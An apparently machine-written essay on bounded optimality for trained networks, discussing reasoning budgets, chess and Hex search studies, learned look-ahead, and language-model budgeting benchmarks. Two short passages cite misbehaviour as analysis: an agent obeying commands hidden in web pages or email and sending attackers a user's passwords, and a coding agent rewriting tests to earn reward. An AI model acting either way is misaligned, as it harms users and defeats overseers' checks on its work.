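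Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Every token of reasoning takes another pass through the network, so the design no longer determines how much computation goes into a decision. The same weights produce one agent function with a limit of 100 reasoning tokens and another with a limit of 100,000. A fixed limit belongs to the machine. If the developer instead pays for each token, the price belongs in the utility function, and a good program has to stop reasoning when more of it isn't worth the money. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists money, deadlines, tokens and the risk of unrecoverable errors among the budgets that AI agents may have to work within, and points out that deciding how much of a budget to use on a decision is part of an agent's computation. Bounded optimality requires weights that handle this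 problem as well as possible over the whole range of tasks, not perfectly each time.

When a model uses a tool such as a calculator, an evaluator can consistently treat the tool as part of the environment or part of the machine, but can't leave it out. If the calculator is part of the environment, a request to it is an action, the result is a percept, and the environment must include the calculator's delays and fees. A model without a calculator that gets long multiplications wrong may be doing as well as its weights allow, but the same mistakes count against a model that has a calculator and doesn't use it. A tool that runs code has a larger effect, because a network that can write and execute programs can use almost anything the computer can do. Holding the network's design fixed then restricts the system much less on tasks that leave enough time to write a program.

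Memory makes it harder to separate the program from the data it works on. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, a note to check the date before booking a flight works like part of its program. Because memory is limited, something also has to determine what the agent keeps. Standard models of decisions with hidden information assume that an agent forms correct beliefs from everything it has observed. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) drops this assumption and models how memories form as part of the agent's decision problem. Bounded optimality should treat memory the same way, since a program can be good or bad at choosing what to remember.

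### The environment

Users may expose a network to a different distribution of situations from the one it was trained on. Lewis and colleagues make a similar distinction between the environment that shaped a program and the one in which researchers observe it. A network can be nearly optimal on its training distribution and perform poorly on the users' distribution. Performance on the training distribution indicates how well training worked, but the decision to use the network should depend on its performance on the users' distribution.

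Suppose the designer of the mail sorter can install any single network and chooses the 2-second one, which is best when letters come 0 to 10 seconds apart. In December letters come faster, 0 to 2 seconds apart, with every gap in that range equally likely. The 2-second network then never finishes in time, so it is worth nothing. A 1-second network would be worth 0.5 × 0.593 = 0.297.

The best choice for the whole year depends on how the designer combines the two environments. If one letter in twelve arrives under December conditions, the 2-second network is best on average, with a value of 0.612 compared with 0.514 for the 1-second network. But if the designer wants the highest value in the worst month, the 1-second network is best, because its value never falls below 0.297. Russell and Subramanian's basic definition uses the average. For a system whose rare failures are catastrophic, an evaluator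 may prefer to use the worst case, or keep the average and give those failures a very large negative utility.

An opponent makes the problem harder because the environment then depends on the policy. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, show that an agent should value an action by its average outcome if the environment is indifferent, by its worst outcome if the environment is another agent with exactly opposite interests, and by its best outcome if their interests coincide. They also observe that an agent that examines its options in a fixed order is vulnerable to an adversary who rearranges them, and that a random order protects against this. A fixed set of test situations can't represent such an adversary, so the evaluator has to ask how each program would do against an attacker who had studied it.

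This applies to AI agents that read web pages and email. Foster explains that they interpret what they read with the same mechanism they use to interpret their users' instructions, so an attacker can hide commands in a page or an email. On ordinary pages, an agent that obeys every instruction it reads may do as well as a more careful agent and finish sooner. But if attackers wrote some of the pages, an agent with the same policy might send them the user's passwords.

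### The goal

Russell and Subramanian placed the utility function outside the agent, which leaves open what goal it should represent. For a trained network, the main candidates are the training objective, the developer's intention and whatever the system itself pursues.

The training objective is the easiest goal to measure, but a network can be ideal by that measure and still give bad answers. Suppose 70 percent of the documents that answer a certain question give the same wrong answer and the rest give the right one. Each answer is a single token, and nothing in the preceding text distinguishes the right documents from the wrong ones. Training for prediction minimizes the average of −log q, where q is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. This average is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the documents, so the best possible network gives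 the wrong answer a probability of 0.7. The system is then right 30 percent of the time if it samples from these probabilities, and never right if it always picks the most probable token. A network with the same design could be right every time despite having a worse training score.

The developer's intention is usually closer to what people care about, but it rarely exists as a formula. Foster notes that the goals people give AI agents are often incomplete or conflicting. Evaluators instead use something they can measure, such as a score on a set of test tasks, and their verdict applies to that substitute.

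Judging a system by the goal it pursues helps distinguish incompetence from competent pursuit of the wrong goal. For example, a delivery robot might train only in buildings where the mail room is next to the elevator. In a new building where the mail room is elsewhere, it goes quickly and skillfully to the elevator instead, and delivers no mail. Its policy is poor for delivering mail but may be close to the best its hardware allows for reaching elevators. However, it is hard to know what a system's goal is. Ortega and colleagues point out that for any policy, someone can construct an objective that it optimizes.

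In a famous experiment on human reasoning, the verdict depends on both the goal and the environment. The experimenter shows people four cards, marked A, K, 7 and 2, each with a letter on one side and a digit on the other. People have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with an A has a 7 on the other side. The correct answer is A and 2, because only an A paired with a digit other than 7 breaks the rule. In one study, 4 percent of people gave this answer and 46 percent chose A and 7.

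Lewis and colleagues rework an explanation by the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, who proposed that people treat the task as a chance to gather information, as they would when learning which symptoms go with which diseases. In everyday life, the properties in such relationships are mostly rare. The table gives the expected value of each choice for two goals, when each property occurs in 10 percent of cases (rare) or 60 percent (common). The values for the two goals are on different scales.

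| Cards turned over | Gaining information, rare | Gaining information, common | Checking the rule, rare | Checking the rule, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and 7 | 36.43 | 46.34 | 99 | 76 |
| A and 2 | 30.29 | 86.31 | 100 | 100 |

Choosing A and 7 is the best way to gain information when the properties are rare, but when they are common it yields only about half as much information as the alternative. It is never the best choice for checking the rule, although with rare properties it scores only one point below the best choice. The explanation accounts for the most popular response, but not for the 33 percent of people who turned over only the A, which is not the best choice under any of these four conditions.

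### Four related standards

Psychologists and computer scientists have developed several standards that resemble bounded optimality. They differ mainly in what they optimize and in how they penalize thinking. Bounded optimality penalizes thinking only through its effect on results, since a slow program acts late and acting late usually leads to worse results.

*Computational rationality* is Lewis and colleagues' name for bounded optimality applied to psychology. It also optimizes the program, and it represents the burden of thinking as limits on the machine, such as the time each mental step takes. It is meant to explain behavior rather than grade it. In one experiment, people responded to a tone by speaking and to a visual pattern by pressing a button. They earned more for fast responses and lost points for responding in the wrong order. Psychologists disagreed about whether the mind can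 select two responses at once, so researchers derived the best program for a machine that can and for one that can't. Both programs produced a pattern of delays that many had taken as a sign of a mental bottleneck, so the delays could have come from a sensible strategy instead.

*Computational rationality* (Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum, 2015) uses the same term more broadly, for a system that optimizes its computations as well as its actions and subtracts a penalty for delay from the value of a better answer. With the mail sorter's accuracy curve and a penalty of 0.1 per second, the best stopping time is about 2.4 seconds. Doubling the penalty reduces this to 1.7 seconds. A real system is usually unsure how much further thought would help, so it estimates the expected net gain and stops when that falls to zero. It can make the estimate during each decision, which is metalevel rationality,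 or follow rules that designers worked out beforehand, which is closer to bounded optimality.

*Resource-rational analysis*, which Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, present as a method for studying the human mind, optimizes the mental strategy, or heuristic. Lieder, in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, defines the best heuristic for a brain B as

h* = argmax, over all heuristics h that B can run, of [expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used]

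Limited resources affect this formula twice: they restrict the available heuristics, and their use is counted as a cost. An analyst should not count a delay in the cost if it has already reduced the utility of the result. In one of Lieder's examples, people choose among gambles that pay up to 25 cents, and looking up a possible payoff costs the equivalent of 1 cent. When one outcome is much more likely than the others, the best heuristic is to look only at what each gamble pays in that outcome and take the first that pays at least about 16 cents. This is Simon's satisficing, with an aspiration level that follows from the costs and payoffs.

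*Information-theoretic bounded rationality* optimizes the probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, borrowed its mathematics from statistical physics. The agent starts with default probabilities Q, and changing them has a cost. It chooses the probabilities P that maximize

sum, over all actions x, of P(x)U(x) − (1/α) × sum, over all actions x, of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

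The second sum measures how far P has moved from the default. A larger α reduces the penalty for moving, and the solution makes P(x) proportional to Q(x)e^(αU(x)). Suppose two actions have utilities 1 and 0, and the default gives each a probability of one half. With α = 0 the agent keeps its default, with α = 1 it takes the better action 73 percent of the time, and with α = 5 it does so more than 99 percent of the time. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches ordinary maximization of expected utility. The mathematics is elegant, but it doesn't represent the program that chooses the action or the time that program takes to run. The second sum can be the same for two actions even if one takes a second to work out and the other a year, so a small value doesn't guarantee that a given chip can find the action in time.

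*Ecological rationality*, associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, studies simple heuristics and the environments in which they work. The Take-The-Best heuristic, for example, compares options on the most informative attribute and ignores the rest unless there is a tie. It does well where a few attributes matter far more than the others. Ecological rationality favors heuristics that use little information and computation, but has no separate term for how much they use. It also doesn't define a single best program, and many of its supporters reject general principles of optimality. An ecological analysis can therefore show that a policy suits its environment without showing how much better another policy could do on the same machine.

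### Choosing the limits after the fact

An obvious objection to bounded optimality is that any behavior can count as optimal if the machine, environment and goal are chosen to fit it, and the formula doesn't rule this out. A program is bounded-optimal if the machine is defined so that no other program can run on it, or if the utility function rewards exactly what the program did.

Some research practice in psychology supports the objection. The last of Lieder's five steps for a resource-rational analysis is to revise the assumed goal or limits when people's behavior differs from the predictions. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) also treat such a mismatch as a reason to revise the theory of people's limits, and they write that the assumption of optimality is "maintained (but not tested)". Lewis and colleagues suggest that the people who turned over only the A in the card experiment may have valued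 their time more highly.

Lewis and colleagues accept that nobody can falsify the framework as a whole, and they propose judging it by its usefulness. But they argue that predictions from a particular combination of machine, environment and goal can still be wrong, because researchers derive the best program from these inputs instead of choosing it to fit the behavior they want to explain. For example, Lewis and colleagues modeled people's eye movements in a word-recognition task, using several versions of the machine with different delays in moving the eyes. The version with all the delays matched people's timing best and the version with none matched it worst, even though the researchers tuned the level of noise separately for each version.

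Lieder allows researchers to stop revising once their assumptions about people's limits are realistic, even if people still do worse than predicted. When he and his colleagues compared people with the best heuristics for choosing among gambles, they found that people were on average at most 88 percent as resource-rational as they could be.

For a trained network, this defense is stronger for the machine than for the goal. Psychologists have to infer many of the brain's limits from behavior, but engineers know how many weights a network has, how many operations each pass takes and how much memory the chip provides. They still have to decide which of these to hold fixed, and they should do so before measuring performance and preferably report results for more than one choice. The network's own goal is not in any specification. If an evaluator infers a goal from the network's behavior, finding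 that the network is optimal for it means little unless the goal also predicts what the network does in new situations.

### The cost of finding the best program

The other main objection is that bounded optimality may have the same problem it was meant to fix in perfect rationality. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski argue in *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (2018) that maximizing expected utility is intractable in most situations, which roughly means that the computation required grows too fast for any realistic machine. But finding the best program can be intractable too. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings.

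Even much smaller design problems can be hard. Russell and Subramanian's method for arranging decision procedures worked for the mail sorter because the procedures' total running time was small. They also report a result by John Binder: if an algorithm can learn about the deadline only by querying its probability at individual times, any algorithm that finds the best sequence needs an exponential number of queries in the worst case.

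Lieder and Griffiths cite the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij for the point that exact solutions to the problems people supposedly solve are often intractable. Van Rooij and her colleagues have made a similar argument about theories in which evolution or learning gives the mind well-adapted heuristics. If finding those heuristics is intractable, there is no general reason to expect either process to find them.

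Lewis and colleagues reply that the machine needs enough computing resources to run the best program, but not to find it. Unlike perfect rationality, which requires behavior beyond any program on the machine, bounded optimality requires behavior that at least one of those programs produces, even if nobody knows which one.

This reply successfully defends the standard, but it does not answer van Rooij's point about learning. Training a neural network is also a search with a limited budget, so we need evidence that it succeeded. Calling a network bounded-optimal merely because it was trained for a long time would assume what needs to be shown.

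The objection is therefore to using bounded optimality as a general design procedure. The procedure remains practical for restricted problems, and Russell and Subramanian note that designers can use efficient methods to get as close as they like to the best sequence of decision procedures.

If another program does better than a trained network on the same machine, in the same environments and for the same goal, the network has an optimality gap at least as large as the difference in performance. Evaluators can therefore show that a gap exists without finding the best program, even when finding it is intractable. Proving that a network has no gap is much harder, because failing to find a better program doesn't show that none exists.

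## Stored responses or search at decision time

Bounded optimality ranks programs by their results, so it does not specify how the best program for a given machine would work. That program could be a network that answers in one pass, a search that compares possible futures, or a network that guides a search. Which is best depends on how much the machine can store and whether further computation when deciding is worth the time it takes.

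### The value of a computation

The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the time:

value = (expected utility of the action chosen after the computation) − (expected utility of the action chosen without it) − (cost of the time)

Suppose a chess program estimates that move A wins with probability 0.60 and move B with probability 0.50. Examining B for ten more seconds would raise its estimate for B to 0.80 with probability 0.25 and lower it to 0.40 with probability 0.75. If the estimate rises, the program switches to B, and its estimated chance of winning increases by 0.20. Otherwise it still plays A, so the expected improvement from the search is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05.

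Early in the game, each second used might lower the program's chance of winning by 0.002, because it leaves less time for later moves. The ten-second computation then has a value of 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, so the program should go ahead with it. When the clock has almost run out, each second might lower the chance of winning by 0.01. The same computation then has a value of 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so the program should play A at once.

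A computation that cannot change the decision brings no benefit, however much information it yields. If the examination could only move the estimate for B to 0.55 or 0.45, with equal probability, the program would play A in both cases. But two computations can be worthwhile together even if the first is worthless alone. Suppose that after an estimate of 0.55, another ten seconds would change it to 0.75 or 0.35, again with equal probability. That second examination would bring an expected improvement of 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. The program has an even chance of reaching it, so the whole plan brings an average improvement of 0.0375. Early in the game, the time used subtracts 0.02 for the first examination and an average of 0.01 for the second. This leaves a net gain of 0.0075, which a program that valued each examination separately would miss by stopping too early.

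Working out these values also takes time, so the best program may follow a fixed rule for when to stop searching, or use stored responses instead of searching. Stored responses have a further advantage under bounded optimality, which doesn't count the computation that produced them.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a program can play chess using stored responses. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a very strong chess program that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. At 50 milliseconds per move, this produced 15.3 billion estimates from about 530 million positions, work that would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

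They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these values. The largest had 270 million weights. It scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without examining the opponent's replies. Memorization cannot explain its play, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

The table gives results from a tournament in which each pair of players played 400 games. The players include Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. Both normally combine a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows promising moves to a new position, uses the network to evaluate that position, and updates the estimates for the moves that led there. A "policy network alone" runs no simulations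 and plays the move to which the network assigns the highest probability.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (labeled the data) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |
| Leela, policy network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
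| AlphaZero, policy network alone | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |

Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below another is expected to score about 9 percent of the available game points. The 270M network was rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that labeled its data, so it had learned much of that program's skill but remained clearly weaker. Search added 566 Elo points to Leela's policy network and 693 to AlphaZero's.

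In fast games on Lichess, the 270M network earned a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. One possible reason is that people resign lost games while programs play on, and the network was bad at finishing games it was winning. When many moves scored close to 100 percent, it could switch between winning plans without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that if the five best moves all scored above 99 percent and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the system played Stockfish's choice. The system therefore used a little search, but only when it was already winning easily.

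These results show that search helps when a program has enough computation for it, but not which program is better at equal computation, because the players in the table used very different amounts. Leela with 400 simulations runs its network hundreds of times per move, while Leela's policy network alone runs once. The 270M network runs about 30 times per decision, once for each legal move in a typical position. Ruoss and colleagues call their models "impractical in terms of speed", but they wanted to know whether a network could match a search in principle, and explicitly set efficiency aside.

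A fair test would fix the number of operations per move and compare different ways of using them. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network with 9 million weights, which reached 2025 Elo. One pass through it takes roughly a thirtieth of the computation of a pass through their 270M network, so it could evaluate about 30 times as many positions with the same computation. The 270M network's 274-point lead is over the small network without search, and the tournament did not include the small network with a search of that size. Network design also matters, since a more efficient chess network by Daniel Monroe and colleagues plays better than the 270M network with less computation.

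The two Stockfish entries allow a comparison at roughly equal time. The labeling version spends 50 milliseconds on each of about 30 legal moves, or about 1.5 seconds in total. The version that can divide 1.5 seconds freely among the moves is rated 224 points higher. The labeling version has to spend as long on hopeless moves as on serious candidates, and examining a hopeless move almost never changes the decision.

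### How much search can training replace?

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much extra search makes up for less training in Hex. The two players in Hex take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, varying their size and the length of training, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. On the 9 × 9 board, Jones tested players that searched between 1 and 512 positions per move.

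For every tenfold increase in training computation, a player needed only about one-fifteenth as much computation per move to reach the same strength, until the search shrank to a single position. If the network's size stays the same, a player that searches 225 positions per move could drop to one after a hundredfold increase in training computation. Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less computation during play than in training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's proposed explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

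This exchange rate implies a rule for anyone who must supply the computation for both training and search. Near the lowest combined total, 1 percent more training saves about 1.18 percent of the search, since 10^1.18 is about 15. The combined total is therefore lowest when training uses about 1.18 times as much computation as all the searches over the system's lifetime. A system that will make only a few decisions should get little training and search a lot for each one, while a system that will make billions should get much more training. The rule follows from Jones's figures but is not in the paper. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook, raises the same question of how to divide a fixed amount of computation between training a stronger model and computing more for each query, but for current models.

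Bounded optimality gives a different answer because it doesn't count the resources used in training. Any training that improves the weights is worthwhile, and the program should then search for as long as further search is worth the time it takes. Hex on a small board is also a favorable case for stored responses, since Jones's best players matched a program that plays 9 × 9 Hex perfectly. In chess, even Leela's heavily trained network gained hundreds of Elo points from search.

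AlphaZero's method also links the two approaches, because the network's stored responses are compressed results of earlier searches. During training, a search guided by the network chooses the moves, and the training algorithm then adjusts the network to predict how often the search explored each move.

### Look-ahead inside a network

A network may also do something like a search within a single pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela's policy network, which has 109 million weights in 15 layers. They used about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must capture it, a move that makes sense only because White can then give checkmate with a rook.

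Leela keeps separate internal values for each square of the board, so the researchers could test which squares mattered. They changed one small detail of a position, ran the network on the altered board, and copied the internal values for a single square into a run on the original board. In a middle layer, the square where the player's second move would land (the rook's square in the example) had an unusually large effect. Replacing its values typically lowered the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 percent.

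Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple probe, a small model that reads a network's internal values, to predict the player's next move after the opponent's reply. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights. They studied only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela does compare them, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

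Similar evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned from reward alone, with no built-in model of the game and no search procedure. Simple probes could read from the agent's internal values the direction in which it would later push a box off each square. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and the agent revised routes that turned out to be blocked. The researchers could steer the agent's behavior by altering its internal plan. The plans appeared in training at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation.

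*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a closely related network. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route reaches an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that an alternative can form. Erasing the information in the 59 groups of internal values that hold these routes lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 groups. Giving the network extra time by showing it the opening position ten times before it acts raises its solve rate by 4.7 percent, and the network often pauses for a few steps before moving.

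So a trained network can contain a procedure for working out an answer as well as stored answers, but it may not act on the procedure's result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move Leela's policy network would choose if its computation ended after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle or late layer, but the final layers replaced it. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found the usual signs of look-ahead in them. About 87 percent involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet, safe move instead.

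The cause seems to be a learned preference for safety. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's internal values at one layer so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change fixed 519 failures and caused 129 new ones, raising the solve rate from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent. Hardware limits cannot explain these mistakes, since the same network had already found the right move. The training objective did not favor them either. When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 percent of the search went to the correct move. Such positions were probably too rare in training for the network to learn the exception. The mistakes count against the network only if puzzles are the environment of interest, because the same caution may help in ordinary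 games.

The complete Leela program can correct the error by searching outside the network, and it solves the forgotten puzzles if given enough simulations. It needs more simulations because the network's bias toward safe moves directs the search to other moves at first. On puzzles where the network's choice is right, its final layer saves computation. In a program that combines stored responses with search, the quality of the stored responses determines how much search is needed.

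A network that has learned to look ahead still differs clearly from an outside search in how long it can compute. Leela's policy network runs the same 15 layers for every position, easy or hard, while an outside search can continue for as long as the result is worth the time. The Sokoban agent falls between these cases. It carries its internal state from one step to the next, so it can deliberate longer by waiting.

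### How long language models reason

Language models can also deliberate longer by writing out more reasoning before they answer. Whether a model should continue depends on the value of computation, and researchers have begun to measure how well models make this decision.

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave models a puzzle of varying size. In each trial, the model sees which of 3 to 16 variables are on and whether the outcome is on. It also gets the rule linking two of the variables to the outcome, such as AND (the outcome is on only when both are on) or XOR (only when exactly one is on), and has to identify those two variables. There are 3 possible pairs with 3 variables and 120 with 16.

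One natural strategy is to check each pair in turn against all the trials, which requires keeping only one pair in mind. The other is to go through the trials in turn and eliminate every pair that does not fit, which requires keeping track of all the remaining pairs. Hu and colleagues tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Thinking, and two related models without special training in reasoning, on 3,000 puzzles covering ten rules. Another language model classified the strategies and agreed with human labels 86 percent of the time.

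The models mostly checked pairs one by one when there were very few variables. They shifted toward elimination as the number of variables grew, and slightly back when they had more trials. The shift was smaller on XOR puzzles, and the Qwen models hardly used elimination. The models also wrote more as the puzzles grew, and more for XOR than for other rules. DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to perfect accuracy throughout. DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the special training, got worse on large XOR puzzles and failed almost immediately when it had to answer without reasoning.

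Hu and colleagues interpret the choice of strategy as a sensible response to the resources each strategy requires, and suggest that the models avoid elimination on XOR puzzles because each trial rules out few pairs. But if each variable is on half the time, independently of the others, an XOR trial eliminates half of the wrong pairs on average, and an AND trial at most 37.5 percent. The difference in strategy is more likely to come from how much the model has to keep track of. When the outcome of an AND trial is on, the model can rule out every variable that was off and keep a short list of those that remain. XOR trials eliminate only combinations, so the model has to keep a long list of pairs. Avoiding elimination on XOR puzzles could therefore still be a good use of limited memory.

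The results support the claim that models change strategy in a sensible direction, which is weaker than the paper's broader conclusion that resource-rational behavior emerges without any reward for saving computation. The experiment did not penalize models for using extra tokens, and Hu and colleagues did not calculate the best strategy for any size of penalty. Puzzle size also accounted for only a modest part of the variation in strategy. Hu and colleagues mention the possibility that models reason longer because they need the extra text to keep track of intermediate results.

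### Several problems under one budget

In *R^3-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), each model had to solve as many of six problems as it could under one shared budget, so any computation it used on one problem was unavailable for the others. There were 50 such contests in each of mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. Every contest had three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order. In one setting the models could only write text, and the budget limited their tokens. In the other they could run code, and the budget limited their actions. Each budget was either 20 or 80 percent of what the same model used without a limit.

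To estimate what better budgeting could achieve, the researchers also ran every model on each problem separately, five times at each of five budget levels. From these results, they calculated which division of the shared budget would have solved the most problems. This hindsight benchmark was higher than the models' actual scores in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, setting, budget and field, and equal in the other. In the text-only setting, it was higher by an average of 1.16 problems out of six.

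Part of that difference arises because the benchmark picks budget levels after seeing the results. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem at each of five budget levels. With five runs per level, the highest observed success rate will average about 75 percent, and a benchmark whose budget allows any level will select the level with that rate. The true loss from poor budgeting is therefore smaller than the reported loss, though it is hard to tell by how much.

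Dividing the budget equally also appeared to beat the models' own choices in some cases. In the text-only setting with the 80 percent budget, it did so for three of the six main models according to the paper's abstract, or four according to the detailed results. But Wang and colleagues calculated the equal-share results from 25 separate runs of each problem, without running the models with equal shares. They counted a problem as solved if any of those runs had succeeded within one sixth of the budget. A model with a 10 percent chance of such a success on each run would get credit about 93 percent of the time, so this comparison is weak evidence that equal shares would work better in practice.

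The models' behavior during the contests is more informative. In the text-only setting, every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both budgets, although the problems were in random order. With the 20 percent budget, models used between 20.5 and 52.9 percent of their output on the first problem, while an equal split would have given it 16.7 percent. In one coding contest, a DeepSeek model used all ten of its actions on the third problem, failed to solve it, and never started the other five. The separate runs suggested that it could have solved four of those with eight actions.

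Ten human annotators read all 18,000 contest records. Five of the six main models did substantial work on more than half of the problems, but only DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed strategy in a resource-rational way in more than 50 percent of its contests. The annotators counted a change as resource-rational if the model responded to something new it had learned and took account of costs, prospects or the remaining budget. The 50 percent line is only a reference point, since a model with a good initial plan may have no reason to change it. The annotators also needed a quotation as evidence, so they gave no credit to a model that changed its plan without writing down why. This matters especially for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which ran with extended reasoning switched off and so had tiny token budgets. Under the tighter limit, GPT-5.5 had 36 tokens for six abstract reasoning problems.

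The strongest evidence of avoidable loss comes from a rule the researchers imposed on three of the models as they worked with tools on the 20 percent budget. Each model had to try every problem once before using a second action on any of them. In programming, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score from 2.60 to 4.10 problems out of six, GLM-5.2's from 2.02 to 2.92, and Hy-3's from 1.00 to 1.56. These were real runs, unlike the hindsight benchmark, and enforcing the rule takes almost no computation, so a better program for the same budget existed in all three cases. In abstract reasoning, however, the rule lowered Hy-3's score from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A first attempt at a programming problem produces compiler messages and test results that indicate whether another action is likely to help. In mathematics and abstract reasoning, it often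 uses up budget without indicating where more would help.

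## Why training might find the best program

There is a good argument that training should bring a network close to the best program its machine can run, and in some small tasks it does. But in Wang and colleagues' contests, first trying every problem once raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score, and training had not taught it to do that.

### The argument and its premises

A training algorithm tries different settings of a network's weights and keeps the changes that raise the score. Each setting is a program that the machine can run, so the algorithm never aims at an ideal reasoner that no machine could implement. Bounded optimality asks for the most valuable of all the programs the machine can run. With θ standing for a setting of the weights, training has a very similar aim:

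θ* = argmax, over all settings θ, of the average score of θ on the training episodes

The two aims lead to equally good programs if four premises hold:

- The training score matches the goal.
- The network design contains good programs, so that some setting of the weights does about as well as anything else the machine could run.
- The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, finds such a setting.
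- Training conditions resemble the conditions of use.

The score may not match the goal, even if the rest of training works well. The best possible predictor of text will repeat a wrong answer if most documents contain it. In reinforcement learning, suppose a coding agent gets reward whenever a set of tests passes. Weights that make it rewrite the tests then score as well as weights that make it fix the bug, and a better optimizer is more likely to find the weights that rewrite the tests. A similar problem can arise with delay. If slow answers get less reward in training, the algorithm will favor weights that don't waste time, without anyone having to work out the value of each computation. But if only correctness counts, the score doesn't discourage a model from reasoning for too long.

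The premise about the network design is true by definition if only the weights can vary, but it can easily be false if the chip may run any code, as it was for the mail sorter with a single slow network.

### A guarantee for programs built from learned rules

Russell and Subramanian proved a version of the argument for machines that run decision rules in sequence, like the mail sorter with its 40 networks. A learning algorithm takes training episodes from the real environment, along with the utility of each, and produces one rule for every possible running time. It also estimates each rule's quality, and the designer uses these estimates to choose a sequence.

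Two kinds of error can make the result worse than the best program. A learned rule may fall short of the best rule with the same running time, by at most ε. The estimate of its quality may also be wrong, by at most ε_q. Theorem 7 in their paper limits the combined loss for the finished program l:

V(l_opt, M, **E**) − V(l, M, **E**) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

To see why, take the best program and replace each of its rules with the learned rule of the same running time. The loss in the program's value is a weighted average of the losses in its rules, so the value of the new program, s, is at most ε below that of the best program. But the designer knows only the estimates, and may choose a different program, l, because it appears at least as good as s. The estimates understate the value of s by at most ε_q and overstate the value of l by at most ε_q, so the true value of l is at most 2ε_q below that of s.

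For example, suppose learning produces versions of procedures A, B and C with qualities of 0.18, 0.48 and 0.68, each 0.02 below the best version of that procedure. The designer underestimates A and B by 0.05 and overestimates C by the same amount. On the original machine, running C alone appears to be worth 0.3 × 0.73 = 0.219, and running B alone 0.5 × 0.43 = 0.215. The designer therefore installs C, whose true value is 0.3 × 0.68 = 0.204. The loss compared with the best possible value of 0.25 is 0.046, which is within the limit of 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.12.

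The guarantee holds only with high probability, because an unlucky sample of episodes can mislead the learning algorithm. If learning and estimation each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of missing their margins for a given rule, the chance of at least one miss across 40 rules is at most 4 percent.

The theorem assumes two of the four premises, that the algorithm observes the real utility and that it trains in the real environment. It also assumes that the designer knows the running times and the distribution of deadlines. The hardest part of training is making ε small, and for that Russell and Subramanian relied on a further assumption.

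### When finding the best rule is intractable

Russell and Subramanian assumed that the rules come from a class that is *agnostically learnable*. An agnostic learner makes no assumption about the environment and doesn't need any rule in the class to be correct. It only has to come within ε of the best rule in the class, with high probability and from a manageable number of examples. They cited proofs by Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie that some classes can be learned this way.

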